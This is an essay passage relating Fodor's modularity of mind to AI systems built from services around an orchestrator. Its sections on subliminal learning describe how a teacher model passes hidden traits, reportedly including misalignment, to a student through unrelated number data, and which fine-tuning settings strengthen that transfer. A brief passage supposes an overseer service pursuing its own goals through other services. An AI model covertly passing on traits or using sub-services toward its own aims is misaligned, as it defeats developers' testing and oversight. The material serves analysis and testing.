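Σ zᵤ,

where zᵤ is the output of component u and the sum runs over everything that comes before v, including the text itself. A neuron specialised in arithmetic can therefore receive what the language neurons have added, along with any trace of the user's mood. The only firm restrictions come from order, since a component can't read the output of later layers, or of words that come later in the text.

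This may also explain why AlKhamissi and colleagues found that disabling language units left the models unable to do any task posed in words, whereas people with damage confined to the brain's language areas can often still do arithmetic. AlKhamissi and colleagues set units in the stream itself to zero, and every later component reads the stream. Han and colleagues disabled neurons inside the layers and left the stream's other contents alone.

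A neuron may well give no weight to most of what it receives. Han and colleagues suggest that specialisation arises because separate neurons keep different computations from interfering with one another, which is some reason to expect a degree of insulation. But they point out that predicting the next word near the end of a detective novel may take deduction, insight into motives and knowledge of how bullets travel at once. Parts that couldn't use one another's results would be poor at predicting that word.

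Researchers could test for insulation by adapting the fixed-request test. They would keep the sum 86 + 15 the same, change the surrounding text from a hotel bill to an angry letter, and record whether the output of the arithmetic neurons changed. Han and colleagues changed the problem instead of its surroundings, and they leave the flow of information between specialised parts to future work. Writers who think specialisation is enough to make something a module could already call these parts modules, but a tester could not assume that they work the same way in every context.

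### Services that share a base model

Dissociation between services is easy to arrange. If the translation service in the travel composite fails, the operator can shut it down, and the search and payment services will still run. This works even if the orchestrator, the search service and the translation service are copies of one base model with different standing instructions.

The copies can still share a weakness. Suppose the base model misreads a Portuguese legal phrase, and the developer has added a second copy to check the translations. The translation service gets the clause wrong, and the checker approves the error because it misreads the phrase in the same way. Even if both services are perfectly encapsulated and each behaves as it would alone, they fail together because their stores, s, contain the same flaw.

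How much a checker helps depends on two probabilities. Let e be the translation service's error rate, c the probability that the checker is wrong when the translation service is wrong, and a the probability that they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. If the composite flags only disagreements, the share of clauses with an undetected error is

e × c × a.

Suppose each clause has three possible readings and the translation service misreads 200 of 10,000 clauses. A checker with the same 2% error rate but independent errors would misread about four of those 200, and would choose the same wrong reading as the service on about two. If the checker is a copy that misreads 150 of the 200 and chooses the same wrong reading in 97% of those cases, about 146 errors go undetected.

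The figure of 97% comes from a real pair of related models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two Llama models chose the same wrong option on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. One was apparently a version of the other that could also read images. The average for all pairs was 60%, and random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33%.

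Choosing a checker from another company therefore helps, but the checker may still make some of the same mistakes. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of their shared errors, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together. The paper suggests overlapping training data as one cause.

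A tester can measure c and a directly by giving both services the same difficult clauses and comparing their mistakes. Testing each service separately gives only the two error rates, which aren't enough to tell an independent checker from a copy.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A shared base model can also let one service change another without people noticing. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the design in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and fine-tune a student, a fresh copy of the same base model, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction, yet it often answers "cat" when asked for its favourite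 animal.

A teacher model can pass on harmful traits as well as harmless ones, such as a fondness for cats. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites experiments in which a misaligned teacher passed on some of its misalignment.

*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains why a common starting point could matter. Let θ₀ be the weights of the base model, and suppose the teacher's weights are θ₀ + εd, where d is a direction of length one and ε is a small distance. Training on the teacher's numbers changes the student's weights by δ. The square of the student's distance from the teacher then changes by

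‖δ‖² − 2ε(δ · d).

If δ points even partly in the direction d, and the step is small enough, this quantity is negative and the student moves closer to the teacher. The numbers have nothing to do with cats, but learning to imitate them can still push the student's weights toward the teacher's. The derivation assumes a teacher with altered weights, so it doesn't directly cover a teacher that was only given an instruction. Researchers still disagree about the mechanism in that case.

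The strength of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The lower the addition's rank, the fewer independent directions it can change the weights in. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), Feng, Springer and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. A student that could change all its weights named the cat 3% of the time, while one trained with rank-1 LoRA did so 87% of the time.

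The effect seems to come from restraint on training in general, not from LoRA in particular. Nief and colleagues had concluded that it was an artefact of LoRA, strongest at middling ranks. Feng and colleagues then tuned the learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for each rank, and found that transfer fell steadily as rank rose. They could also strengthen transfer by penalising large changes to the weights or by adding more lists. Developers who restrain fine-tuning to prevent side effects may therefore be strengthening this one.

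The effect also depends on the model and its instructions. Nief and colleagues didn't find it in Llama 3.1, and in other models it usually appeared only when training and testing used the same standing instructions. One student model learned from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, under instructions that began "You are ChatGPT". The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under those instructions, but in only 0.9% under instructions that called it Qwen. A tester could easily miss such a trait by leaving out the instructions that the service will have on release.

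Using different base models gives considerable protection. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), subliminal learning is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, but Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different bases. With a related method that uses ordinary written answers instead of numbers, traits transfer more easily between models, but the data keep faint traces of the trait, which people and models can often spot.

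Like any other training, subliminal learning doesn't violate encapsulation. It also doesn't break Drexler's rule that a component can't transfer information it doesn't have. The teacher has the trait, and the numbers it generates must carry some information about that trait, even if a person reading them can't see it. Two services that exchange messages during a booking don't retrain each other, so subliminal learning can't occur in that exchange.

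This could happen if the developer later fine-tunes the translation service on the orchestrator's logs. Suppose both services have the same base model, and the orchestrator has standing instructions to favour one hotel chain. The preference might still show up in the translations even if the developer removed every mention of the chain from the logs. The developer would do better to test the fine-tuned service on cancellation terms from that chain and its rivals, using the instructions it will have on release.

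## Why central thought resists modularity, and what that means for orchestrators

The translation and payment services in the travel composite do limited jobs, and a developer can encapsulate them without much loss. The orchestrator decides what to do, which Fodor considered the work of a central system. He argued that no encapsulated system can do that work. If he was right, developers learn the least from isolated tests of the orchestrator, the service with the most influence over a composite.

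### The argument step by step

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. Central systems fix beliefs, which means they settle what a person takes to be true.
2. Fixing beliefs is an isotropic and Quinean process.
3. Encapsulated systems cannot carry out isotropic and Quinean processes.
4. So encapsulated systems cannot fix beliefs (from 2 and 3).
5. Modules are encapsulated.
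6. So modules do not fix beliefs (from 4 and 5), and central systems are not modules (from 1).

A process is isotropic if anything the thinker knows could turn out to bear on the answer. Fodor says that botany in principle constrains astronomy, "if only we could think of ways to make them connect". Carruthers links solar physics with the theory of evolution in an example, and the two fields have a well-known history of contact. In the 1860s Lord Kelvin calculated that the sun had probably not lit the earth for more than 100 million years, which seemed too short for natural selection. Physicists resolved the difficulty when they discovered that nuclear fusion powers the sun. Facts about atomic nuclei therefore bore on whether Darwin was right, though nobody in 1862 would have listed them as relevant evidence.

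A process is Quinean, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, if the support for a hypothesis depends on the whole body of belief. People prefer hypotheses that are simple and that disturb little of what they already accept, and they can't judge either quality by looking at one hypothesis alone. In the 1840s, astronomers could explain why Uranus was straying from its predicted path by supposing that an unseen planet was pulling on it or by giving up Newton's law of gravity. Either explanation would have fitted the observations of Uranus, but most of the rest of astronomy depended on Newton's law, so they looked for a planet and found Neptune. When Mercury strayed as well, they looked for another planet, but there was none, and this time they had to give up Newton's theory.

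Step 2 is the premise that most needs support, and Fodor supports it with an analogy. *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1985), a summary of his book, describes scientific discovery as ordinary thinking on a larger scale. The argument requires everyday thought to be more open than an encapsulated system allows, but not as open as science. It therefore still holds if one objects that science is the work of thousands of people over centuries, while someone deciding whether to take an umbrella consults very little.

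### Three ways to resist it

A critic could deny that central processes are global, meaning both isotropic and Quinean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this objection is unlikely to succeed, for the reason just mentioned.

It sees even less chance of success in denying that global processes conflict with encapsulation, which it regards as close to a conceptual truth. The odd exception is a system that keeps its own copy of everything known. Such a system would need nothing from outside, so it could be both encapsulated and isotropic. Fodor's summary excludes this case by also requiring that some information available to other cognitive processes be unavailable to the module.

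The remaining option is to deny that modules have to be encapsulated in Fodor's sense. Carruthers does this, requiring only wide-scope encapsulation. In *Moderately Massive Modularity* he considers a more specific restriction, under which a central module has access only to beliefs that involve its own concepts. Fodor's argument does not rule out modules like these, but his conclusion still stands for the kind he had in mind. The weaker notion also explains less, because if systems may consult one another freely, it is harder to see why damage to one so often leaves the others intact. Whether there are good reasons to believe in central modules is a separate question.

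### The detective story

Mind-reading, in psychology, means working out what other people believe, want and intend. Some psychologists think a module does it. In *How to think about the modularity of mind-reading*, Currie and Sterelny argue that this is unlikely. They ask which information people are systematically blind to when they judge one another. They point to detective stories, whose readers enjoy using remote facts to decide whether a suspect is telling the truth. For example, the time of high tide might disprove a butler's alibi.

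Currie and Sterelny do accept a module at a lower level. In their account, an encapsulated mechanism produces social "markers", which contribute to beliefs about other minds without settling them. For instance, a marker might record that the butler keeps glancing at the door, but any information could be relevant to what we conclude from the glances.

Carruthers replied that the example shows only that a mind-reading system may have to query other systems. On this view, it could get information about the tide from another system without storing any itself. He added that most of a detective's effort goes into physical enquiries about footprints and fingerprints.

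*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* shows how such a system could work by comparing it to the database language SQL. SQL has no built-in concept of flats or railway stations, but once a programmer has defined them, it can find the ten cheapest two-bedroom flats within a mile of a station. The paper's own example is memo, a programming language for modelling how people reason about one another, with built-in rules about knowing, wanting and choosing. To model a student looking for lunch among some food trucks, a programmer supplies the map and the walls, and memo handles the reasoning about what she wants.

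This is a good answer to the view that a specialised system can use only the knowledge it contains. It is a weaker answer to Fodor, because somebody has to decide that the distance to the station matters and the colour of the front door doesn't. In the SQL example, the programmer decides. The butler's case has the same difficulty, because the mind-reading system can request information about the tide only after something has connected the tide with the alibi. Making that connection is the isotropic part of the work. If another system makes it by choosing from everything the person knows, that system looks very much like Fodor's central system.

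The exchange also exposes an ambiguity in wide-scope encapsulation that matters to a tester. The term can mean that certain information is permanently out of a system's reach, or that the system may consult anything, but only a little at a time. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* uses the second meaning. Suppose a service has 1,000 facts around it and can look up at most five. If 900 are permanently out of reach, the tester can ignore those 900. If the service may look up any five, the limit still saves computation, but there are about 8.25 trillion possible sets of five, and she can't safely ignore any of the 1,000 facts.

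### What an orchestrator needs to know

To plan the trip to Lisbon, an orchestrator needs more than the dates, the location of the conference centre and the 900-euro limit. Earlier in the conversation, the user mentioned that her ankle is in plaster. According to an email in her inbox, the conference has moved across town. The payment service's records show that her card expires a week before the hotel charges it.

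Without the remark about the ankle, the orchestrator may book a third-floor room in a hotel with no lift. Without the email, it will find her four nights near an empty building. Without the expiry date, it may choose a hotel that cancels the booking when the charge fails. In each case, every service can fulfil its request exactly.

A developer can add fields for mobility problems and the venue to the form. Each will help, but isotropy means that any fact could turn out to be relevant, so no list of fields can be complete.

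Fodor's argument is about beliefs, but plans have a Quinean side too, since the value of one step depends on the others and on much else. Suppose the flight costs 310 euros, one hotel costs 480 with no refund, and another costs 560 with free cancellation. Both fit the budget. If p is the probability that she will cancel, the average hotel bill is 480 euros for the first and 560(1 − p) for the second. The refundable room is cheaper on average when

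560(1 − p) < 480, that is, when p > 1/7,

or about 14%. The hotel listings contain nothing about p. It depends on whether the organisers have accepted her talk, whether the airline's staff are about to strike, and how ill her father is. An orchestrator that assumed 5% would book the 480-euro room. If the true figure were 40%, the refundable one would have cost an average of 336.

The difficulty continues after the first payment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, Fodor asked how a robot's program could determine which beliefs to re-evaluate after the robot starts acting. Once the orchestrator has paid for the flight, it should check again which hotels fit the remaining budget, and perhaps whether the reception desk will be open when she lands, but it need not check the spelling of the street. It could go through everything if there were few notes,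 but facts often matter only in combination. For example, the plaster cast is a problem because the hotel has no lift. With 200 notes, there are 19,900 pairs to check.

Fodor concluded that the more global a mental process is, the less anybody understands it. Similarly, the more information an orchestrator can use, the less a test with an empty w seems to reveal about it. An orchestrator that only renews parking permits may avoid this problem, because so few facts are relevant to that task.

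Easy cases can also hide the problem. In a commentary printed with Fodor's summary, David Caplan points out that a system with access to everything an organism knows could still appear encapsulated, because hardly any of that knowledge is relevant to a task such as working out the grammar of a sentence. An orchestrator could pass the fixed-request test on simple trips for the same reason.

### Isotropic over what it was given

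A language model takes in its whole context window, which might seem to make an orchestrator isotropic automatically. The mechanism responsible is attention, by which a transformer combines information from different places in a text. Leaving out a scaling factor, the weight that a piece of text j receives is

aⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ) / Σ exp(q · kᵢ),

where q is a vector computed at the current position, kⱼ is a vector computed at j, and the sum runs over all the text the current position can read. The exponential is never zero, so every piece of that text has some weight. Some models save computation by attending to only part of the text, but in the standard design nothing shuts out the remark about the ankle.

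Isotropy requires more than access to information, because it concerns what ought to change a belief. Lee and colleagues' tests with irrelevant text showed that a model can have access to everything in its context window and still give some of it more weight than it deserves.

Attention is also in some tension with the kind of thinking that interested Fodor. Drexler classes attention among operations that retrieve items whose vectors are close to the query's, but for Fodor, higher thought depends on bringing together information from "superficially dissimilar domains". A plaster cast and a lift are probably close enough in any good model, since people have written a great deal about stairs and broken bones, but nuclear physics and natural selection would not have been close in Kelvin's time. Attention may still be able to make remote connections, because training shapes the vectors and the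 model computes new ones at every layer. The worry is more serious when separate software retrieves passages by similarity before the model reads anything. For example, a search of the user's email for "Lisbon hotel" could easily miss a message about her father's operation.

An orchestrator can at best be isotropic over what reaches its context window and what it learned in training. To be isotropic in Fodor's sense, it would need access to everything held anywhere in the composite. An orchestrator that can fetch any of this by calling tools comes close, but like the detective, it first has to think of asking for it.

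If the developer avoids this by putting all of K into the window, nothing relevant is left outside, so the orchestrator trivially satisfies the equation for encapsulation. It is still not a module, because Fodor also requires that a module lack access to some information available elsewhere, and the orchestrator has access to all of it. A tester gains almost nothing from the change, because everything that used to vary in w now varies in x.

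### Holistic impressions and the division of labour

*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, raises an objection to Drexler's model that is close to Fodor's argument, though it does not mention Fodor. While writing the comments, Ngo had to keep in mind a holistic impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations and essays, drew on a wide range of background knowledge, and changed often. Ngo couldn't see how several services could share the task of understanding a high-level idea, or how a single service that understood it could work with another that wrote about it.

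Section 38 of the report that Ngo was discussing can be read as a reply. Drexler argues that broad systems work by coordinating narrower ones, and that human organisations already do superhuman things this way. A chemical company needs organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations, and would gain little by merging the daily work of all four. Knowledge clusters around each task, and the knowledge needed to manage the whole overlaps only slightly with it. A single black-box system that did everything would have to reproduce the same divisions internally, where nobody could see them.

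Much of the travel composite fits this description. The orchestrator has to know that a clause allows cancellation until Friday, but it doesn't need to know any Portuguese grammar. Still, Drexler claims that many bodies of knowledge depend little on one another, while Ngo's example is a task where they depend on one another a lot. Choosing between the two hotels is a small example of such a task. Separate services could estimate the chance of a strike and find the price of a room, but something has to consider their answers together with the father's illness.

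Drexler's most striking evidence can support either side. He describes a translation system from 2017 in which a managing component sends fragments of each sentence to a few "experts", small networks chosen from a pool of thousands. The experts specialised during training without anyone assigning them roles. This supports Drexler's view that even a task that looks indivisible can be divided. But Ngo had never denied that advanced AI could be modular. Ngo objected to requiring that people specify the modules and their connections, or at least understand them, because systems that learn their own divisions would perform better. Drexler's example also fits this objection, since its experts learned their own roles and came to handle what he calls "peculiar" aspects of text.

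Language models offer similar evidence against one of Fodor's expectations. He thought the brain would show little specialisation where every process has access to all the data. Neurons in a transformer have much the same access, yet Han and colleagues found that they partly specialise. A system with such open access can apparently contain specialised parts, at least for fairly short problems.

Ngo also doubted that an overseer, a service that combines the others to perform arbitrary tasks, could stay as bounded as the rest. It would need a broad understanding of the world, and might have to run for very long periods to carry out and monitor complex plans. If it pursued goals of its own, it could use the other services to achieve them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer from bounded services too, and that they would then disagree about how well it could compete. That seems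 right, and Fodor's argument helps to explain what the answer depends on. Dividing the overseer into a planner, a budgeter and a scheduler reduces its performance only a little if the information they use falls into separate clusters, but a great deal if the budgeter often needs information that only the scheduler has.

Ngo also argued that if many services need similar faculties, it will be more efficient to unify them. This prediction has turned out fairly well. Developers now often build several services on one general model, though they still run them as separate copies, so the services are unified mainly in their weights.

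### Modules inside one mind

Drexler's services have to perform specific, known tasks. Ngo thought this requirement essential, because without it one could call each lobe of the human brain a service, and the combination would be as unsafe as any other unified agent. We therefore learn very little about a whole system by calling its parts services.

In Fodor's picture, too, a person has one mind even though her vision and her parser are modules, about as encapsulated as anything in nature. In his summary, the modules give quick, narrow reports, and slower systems with more information correct and integrate those reports. A travel composite with an encapsulated translation service, an encapsulated payment service and an open orchestrator has much the same structure. So even if every service except the orchestrator passed the fixed-request test perfectly, it would not follow that the composite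 is several minds rather than one.

It would not follow that the composite is one mind either. Drexler's chemical company has specialists and a manager who combines their results, and most people would hesitate to call it a mind. A lack of encapsulation also doesn't make two systems into one, since a married couple may tell each other everything and still be two people.

Unlike the modules in Fodor's person, the company's specialists have central systems of their own. The chemist can think about things other than solvents, such as her pension, but a parser can only parse. By that standard, a protein-structure predictor inside a composite is like a module, and a translation service made from a general model is a little more like the chemist, since the model could do many other things. Neither Fodor nor Drexler proposes this as a test of unity, and it leaves open whether an ability that a service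 never uses should count.

Fodor observes that two systems with the same inputs and outputs can differ in whether they can be taken apart into smaller systems. So if one large model made the same bookings as the travel composite, the user couldn't tell which one she was using. An engineer could look inside and count the services, but Fodor's example of a person shows that the number of parts need not match the number of minds.

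A service can therefore be separable and still be part of one mind. An optician can test a driver's eyesight in a quiet room and expect the result to hold on the road, because her vision works much the same way in both places. The test doesn't show whether she will stop at a red light when she is late for work, since that depends on what else she knows and wants. Although her vision can be tested separately, it belongs to the same mind that makes that decision.

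## Massive modularity: whether a mind can be modules throughout

Fodor thought that every mind needs central systems, which can draw on everything the person knows. According to the massive modularity hypothesis, the mind consists entirely of modules, including those that reason and plan, and has no central systems. If a mind can work that way, a developer might be able to build a travel composite without an open orchestrator, and could then learn much more about it by testing each part separately.

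The massive modularity hypothesis comes from evolutionary psychology, which explains the mind as a collection of adaptations to problems that human ancestors faced. Its defenders define a module less strictly than Fodor did, and they don't claim that reasoning has all nine of his marks. How strict their definitions are varies by writer.

### What each writer gave up

In 1989 the psychologist Leda Cosmides proposed that the mind has a module for detecting cheats. Much of the evidence comes from the Wason selection task, in which people see one side of several cards and say which ones they must turn over to check a rule. Barrett and Kurzban, in *Modularity in Cognition* (2006), describe a version in which anyone who has worked for 15 years receives a pension. Only a person with 15 years' service and no pension breaks this rule, so the cards to turn over are "15 years" and "no pension". People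 who took the worker's side tended to look for that case, but those who took the employer's side tended to look for employees with a pension they had not earned, which the rule doesn't forbid.

Cosmides's explanation is that a specialised mechanism detects people who take a benefit without giving what they owe for it or meeting its requirement. Who counts as a cheat then depends on which side of the exchange one is on. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who have trouble with this kind of reasoning also seem to have other social difficulties, so there is little sign that the mechanism can break down by itself.

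Early modules proposed for reasoning were close to Fodor's. Wilson (2008), in *The Drink You Have When You're Not Having a Drink*, points out that Cosmides's module was domain specific and encapsulated, as were the modules for concepts that Dan Sperber proposed in 1994. Sperber later gave up encapsulation. In *Modularity and relevance* (2005), he addressed how a mind made of modules could still be flexible and sensitive to context. By 2007, in a passage that Beaulac quotes, Cosmides and two colleagues were calling Fodor's concept "neither useful nor important" for evolutionary psychologists. To them, a module was a program organised to perform a particular function supplied by evolution.

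The psychologist Steven Pinker likewise defined modules by the operations they perform on information, without a checklist. In comments in Why Evolution Is True's *Pinker weighs in on the evolutionary psychology is impossible paper* (2020), he calls "module" a misleading metaphor and prefers to talk about specialisation. He adds that, as far as he knows, Fodor coined "massive modularity" as a term of abuse.

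Barrett and Kurzban define a module by its specialisation alone. They compare modules to organs, and observe that no list of features would cover skin, the liver and the aorta, though each is specialised for something. A module may be encapsulated or operate mandatorily, but it need not. They keep domain specificity, but define a domain by the form of the input rather than its subject. By that definition, even the rule "if p then q; p; therefore q" has a restricted domain, because it works only on statements of the form "if p then q".

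Barrett and Kurzban don't deny that some systems outside perception are encapsulated. People are reluctant to eat fudge shaped like faeces even when they know it is fudge, somewhat as the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to people who know they are the same length. Critics objected that people would eat the fudge for a small payment, but Barrett and Kurzban reply that nobody would need paying if the knowledge had reached the system that produces disgust.

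Carruthers went through Fodor's list more systematically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he first dropped speed, shallow outputs, innateness and encapsulation in Fodor's sense, and later domain specificity, mandatory operation and dedicated circuits. Two criteria remain, that a module can fail separately and that the rest of the mind cannot access its inner steps. Some of these deletions follow directly from the massive modularity hypothesis. As Beaulac explains, Fodor's modules are fast in comparison with central systems, and if everything is a module, there are no non-modular systems to compare them with.

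Wilson objects to how Carruthers chooses which of Fodor's criteria to drop. It is fair to drop those that reasoning could not meet, but Carruthers also drops some merely because reasoning might not meet them, and that standard would justify dropping the whole list. Wilson calls the result "Clayton's modularity", after a non-alcoholic drink advertised in Australia in the 1980s as the drink you have when you're not having a drink.

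Carruthers would answer that one should not fix the definition in advance. *The Mind is a System of Modules Shaped by Natural Selection* starts from the everyday sense in which a hi-fi is modular, because one can buy the tape deck without the CD player. He then lets the arguments for modularity determine what else a module must be. This approach is reasonable, but it requires those arguments to be good.

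### Evolution and the case for separate parts

In his argument from design, Carruthers claims that evolution can build a complex organism only if its parts can change separately. He concludes that the mind, as a complex product of evolution, probably consists of such parts throughout.

The philosophers Jim Woodward and Fiona Cowie argue that biological traits do not always change separately. An animal could not easily evolve a third lung, because the mechanisms that determine the number of lungs depend on those that make the body symmetrical. Brain development also seems to prevent one area from changing size independently of the others. Services that share a base model are similarly linked. A developer who replaces the model may improve the translations but also change how the search service and the orchestrator behave.

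The argument also has a logical gap. *Structural flaws* (2008) points out that a modular mind is not necessarily the best kind, and that even if it were, evolution might not have produced it. One could claim only that evolution makes modules likely, but the paper argues that this is too weak to support the kind of modularity Carruthers wants.

Cosmides and John Tooby argue more directly that specialised mechanisms solve problems faster and more reliably than general ones, so natural selection would have favoured them. Samuels answers in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis* (1998) that a mind could instead have a few general devices that use a library of specialised programs. Its knowledge would be just as specialised, but it would not have a separate device for each problem.

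Many AI services now use something close to the library design, in which a single general model gets different standing instructions for each job. Their commercial success shows that specialised work doesn't require specialised machinery. It is weaker evidence about brains, because a company can run another copy of a model almost immediately, while an animal has to grow and feed any extra tissue.

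Carruthers also argues from animal minds. A desert ant can track the distance and direction of a food source from its nest, using the time of day and the position of the sun. It can use this information to carry food home or to go back for more. Learning where the nest is takes a very different calculation from learning a grammar, which suggests separate learning systems. If animal minds consist of such systems, and human minds evolved from animal minds by small extensions, then human minds probably consist of them too.

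Wilson replies that most of the animal research Carruthers cites provides little evidence about modularity, even in Carruthers's own sense. A property that survives each small evolutionary change also may not survive many of them together. Our ancestors diverged from those of every other living animal at least five million years ago, which is long enough for our lineage to have lost modularity.

Software can lose separability in the same way. Suppose each release of the translation service lets it read slightly more of the orchestrator's notes and adds half a percentage point to the excess that the fixed-request test measures. A tester might reasonably approve every release, but after thirty the excess would be 15 points, as large as in the earlier example of a service that clearly failed.

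### Whether thinking has to be encapsulated to be affordable

The third argument concerns tractability. A process is tractable if a person can carry it out with the time and energy available. Carruthers assumes that the mind is a computer and infers that all its processes must be tractable. He then claims that a system is tractable only if it has wide-scope encapsulation, meaning that it can consult some outside information but not all of it. He concludes that the mind consists of such systems and is probably modular throughout.

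Samuels objects that tractability limits how much information a system uses, and not how much it could use. A program can find a name in a sorted list of a billion entries by looking at about 30, because each look rules out half of what remains:

log₂ 1,000,000,000 ≈ 30.

The program can access every entry in the list, yet is very fast. Barrett and Kurzban borrow a larger example of the same point from Pinker, an internet search engine, which does a specialised job with access to the whole internet.

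Carruthers could save the premise by counting the program as encapsulated because it consults only 30 entries at a time. But that is encapsulation in the looser, wide-scope sense, and a tester still couldn't ignore any of the billion entries.

The last step of the argument fails too. Even if every module has wide-scope encapsulation, a system that has it doesn't have to be a module, just as an animal with four legs doesn't have to be a horse.

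Brooke-Wilson (2023), in *How Is Perception Tractable?*, questions whether encapsulation makes even perception tractable, which was one of the main reasons for believing in encapsulation. Perception has to reconstruct a detailed scene from poor data in a fraction of a second. He argues that this involves much deeper computational problems than access to information, and that these problems may make the computation needed for access irrelevant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concludes that encapsulation is neither necessary nor sufficient for tractability.

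A travel service can illustrate the second half of that claim. Suppose a customer wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities and supplies all the distances. The service needs no outside information, so it can be fully encapsulated. But the number of possible round trips is

19!/2 ≈ 6 × 10¹⁶,

and a computer that checked a billion a second would need almost two years. A better algorithm finds the answer in seconds from exactly the same information.

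Barrett and Kurzban give a more plausible version of the tractability argument. A mechanism with a narrow function can have information about its problem built in, so it doesn't have to search through endless possibilities. This is a good reason to expect specialised parts, but those parts don't have to be cut off from the rest of the mind.

Developers can't count on computational limits to make services encapsulated. Standard attention compares each piece of text with every earlier piece, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. That growth is substantial but far short of a combinatorial explosion, and developers can still let an orchestrator read a very long conversation.

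These general arguments don't establish that the mind is modular throughout, though it may still be. Because the case for massive modularity as a description of the mind is weak, the philosopher David Villena suggests valuing it as a way to discover hypotheses about psychological traits.

### Getting information to the right module

Fodor raised what he called the input problem. If every module accepts only its own kind of input, something has to route each input to the right module. Suppose one module deals with triangles and another with squares. Whatever sorts the shapes has to accept both, so it is more general than either module. Making the sorter a third module doesn't remove the difficulty, because its domain would still be wider than either of the others.

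The input problem is a problem only for someone who requires every part to be domain specific. A sorter that uses only the shape and its own instructions is fully encapsulated, however many shapes it accepts. The problem therefore gives no reason to think that a mind needs an open central system of the kind Fodor described. Carruthers dropped the requirement of domain specificity, so he can accept a general sorter with little difficulty.

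Barrett answers in *Enzymatic computation and cognitive modularity* (2005) that modules could work without a sorter. Enzymes in a cell float among many molecules, but each binds only those that fit its shape. It changes them and releases the products, which other enzymes may then pick up. Barrett proposes that mental modules could similarly take matching items from a common pool and return their results to it. Modules could also tag items, which would change how other modules treated them.

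Barrett and Kurzban observe that sense organs work without a sorter. Light and sound reach both the eyes and the ears, but the eyes respond only to light and the ears only to sound. An enzyme's domain is also narrower than a sorter's, though one could object that the enzyme has to "check" every molecule it meets. A molecule that doesn't fit fails to bind, and this doesn't depend on any information about what else the molecule might be good for.

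### A router and a shared board

A developer could build the travel composite on either plan. In the first, a general router reads every job and sends it to a service. In the second, services post jobs on a shared board, and each service takes the ones that match its template. For example, the hotel search might post a paragraph labeled "Portuguese, English wanted". The translation service takes it and posts the English with the tag "cancellation terms". A service that extracts deadlines looks for that tag and takes the job.

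For jobs like these, the second version avoids a general router, because checking a label takes no understanding of travel and each service can ignore everything else on the board. A tester can also post the same labelled paragraph for the translation service alone and expect the same result, provided the service reads only the jobs it takes.

The user's first message has no label, though. She writes that her ankle is in plaster and asks for help with the trip to Lisbon. Something has to turn this into jobs of the right form, which requires knowing what might matter to a traveller with a broken ankle. If one service does it, the developer has brought back the orchestrator, or at least the most demanding part of it. If every service checks the original message for jobs it can do, then every service needs a broad understanding of language, and the system still contains the general ability,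 in several copies.

A board also needs some way to settle competing claims. Suppose each service wrongly claims 1% of the jobs that belong to others, and that these mistakes are independent. With n services, the chance that a job attracts at least one wrong claim is

1 − 0.99ⁿ⁻¹.

This is about 9% for ten services and about 63% for a hundred. To keep it below 1% with a hundred services, each could make such mistakes only about once in 10,000 jobs.

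The developer could give each job to the first service that claims it. That rule is general in a sense, because it applies to jobs of every kind, but it is far too simple to count as a central system. It would also make results depend on which service was faster that day. A component that chose the best claim would avoid this, but it would have to assess every kind of job, which would make it much more like the router.

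The hardest case for the board is information that no service claims. A service that books rooms may have no template for plaster casts, and one that handles medical requests may have none for lifts. Information about a guest's cast and the hotel's lift could then both stay on the board while the composite books a third-floor room. The developer can add a template for this combination, but would have to think of every other combination in advance. A board therefore needs no general-purpose part when the jobs come in a known range of forms, as they do for enzymes. Otherwise, whatever writes the labels or reads the claims has to do the general-purpose work.

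### Thoughts that cross domains

The plaster cast and the lift illustrate what Carruthers calls the domain integration problem. Planning and reasoning constantly combine ideas from different domains, here injuries, buildings and hotel bookings. Whatever combines them has to accept ideas from all those domains, so it can't be specific to any one of them. Carruthers proposes that language combines them.

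Carruthers also describes a very simple module for deciding what to do. It takes the strongest current desire, P, and searches for a belief of the form "if Q, then P". If Q is something the animal can do here and now, the animal does it. Otherwise the module searches for something that would bring about Q, and so on, up to a fixed number of steps. Any belief can enter this module, but the module can do very little with it.

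This example shows that a module can accept almost any input and still need little computation. But its planning is limited. It cannot join two beliefs with "and", so it would never infer that a user needs another hotel because the user has a plaster cast and the hotel has no lift. Carruthers readily admits that human practical reasoning is nothing like this.

A different objection comes from intelligence tests. People who do well on one kind of demanding task tend to do well on others, a pattern known as the positive manifold. This may be because a general mechanism contributes to all of them, which would count against a mind made only of specialised modules. But Carruthers allows modules to share parts, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that variation in a shared part could produce the same correlations.

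A simple model shows why the correlations alone can't settle the matter. Let a person's score on task i be

Aᵢ = a·g + b·sᵢ,

where g is common to all the tasks, sᵢ belongs to task i alone, these quantities are independent with variance 1, and a² + b² = 1. The correlation between any two tasks is then a². If a² is 0.3, the correlation is 0.3 whether g measures a general reasoner that does most of the work or one shared component, such as short-term memory, that every module uses.

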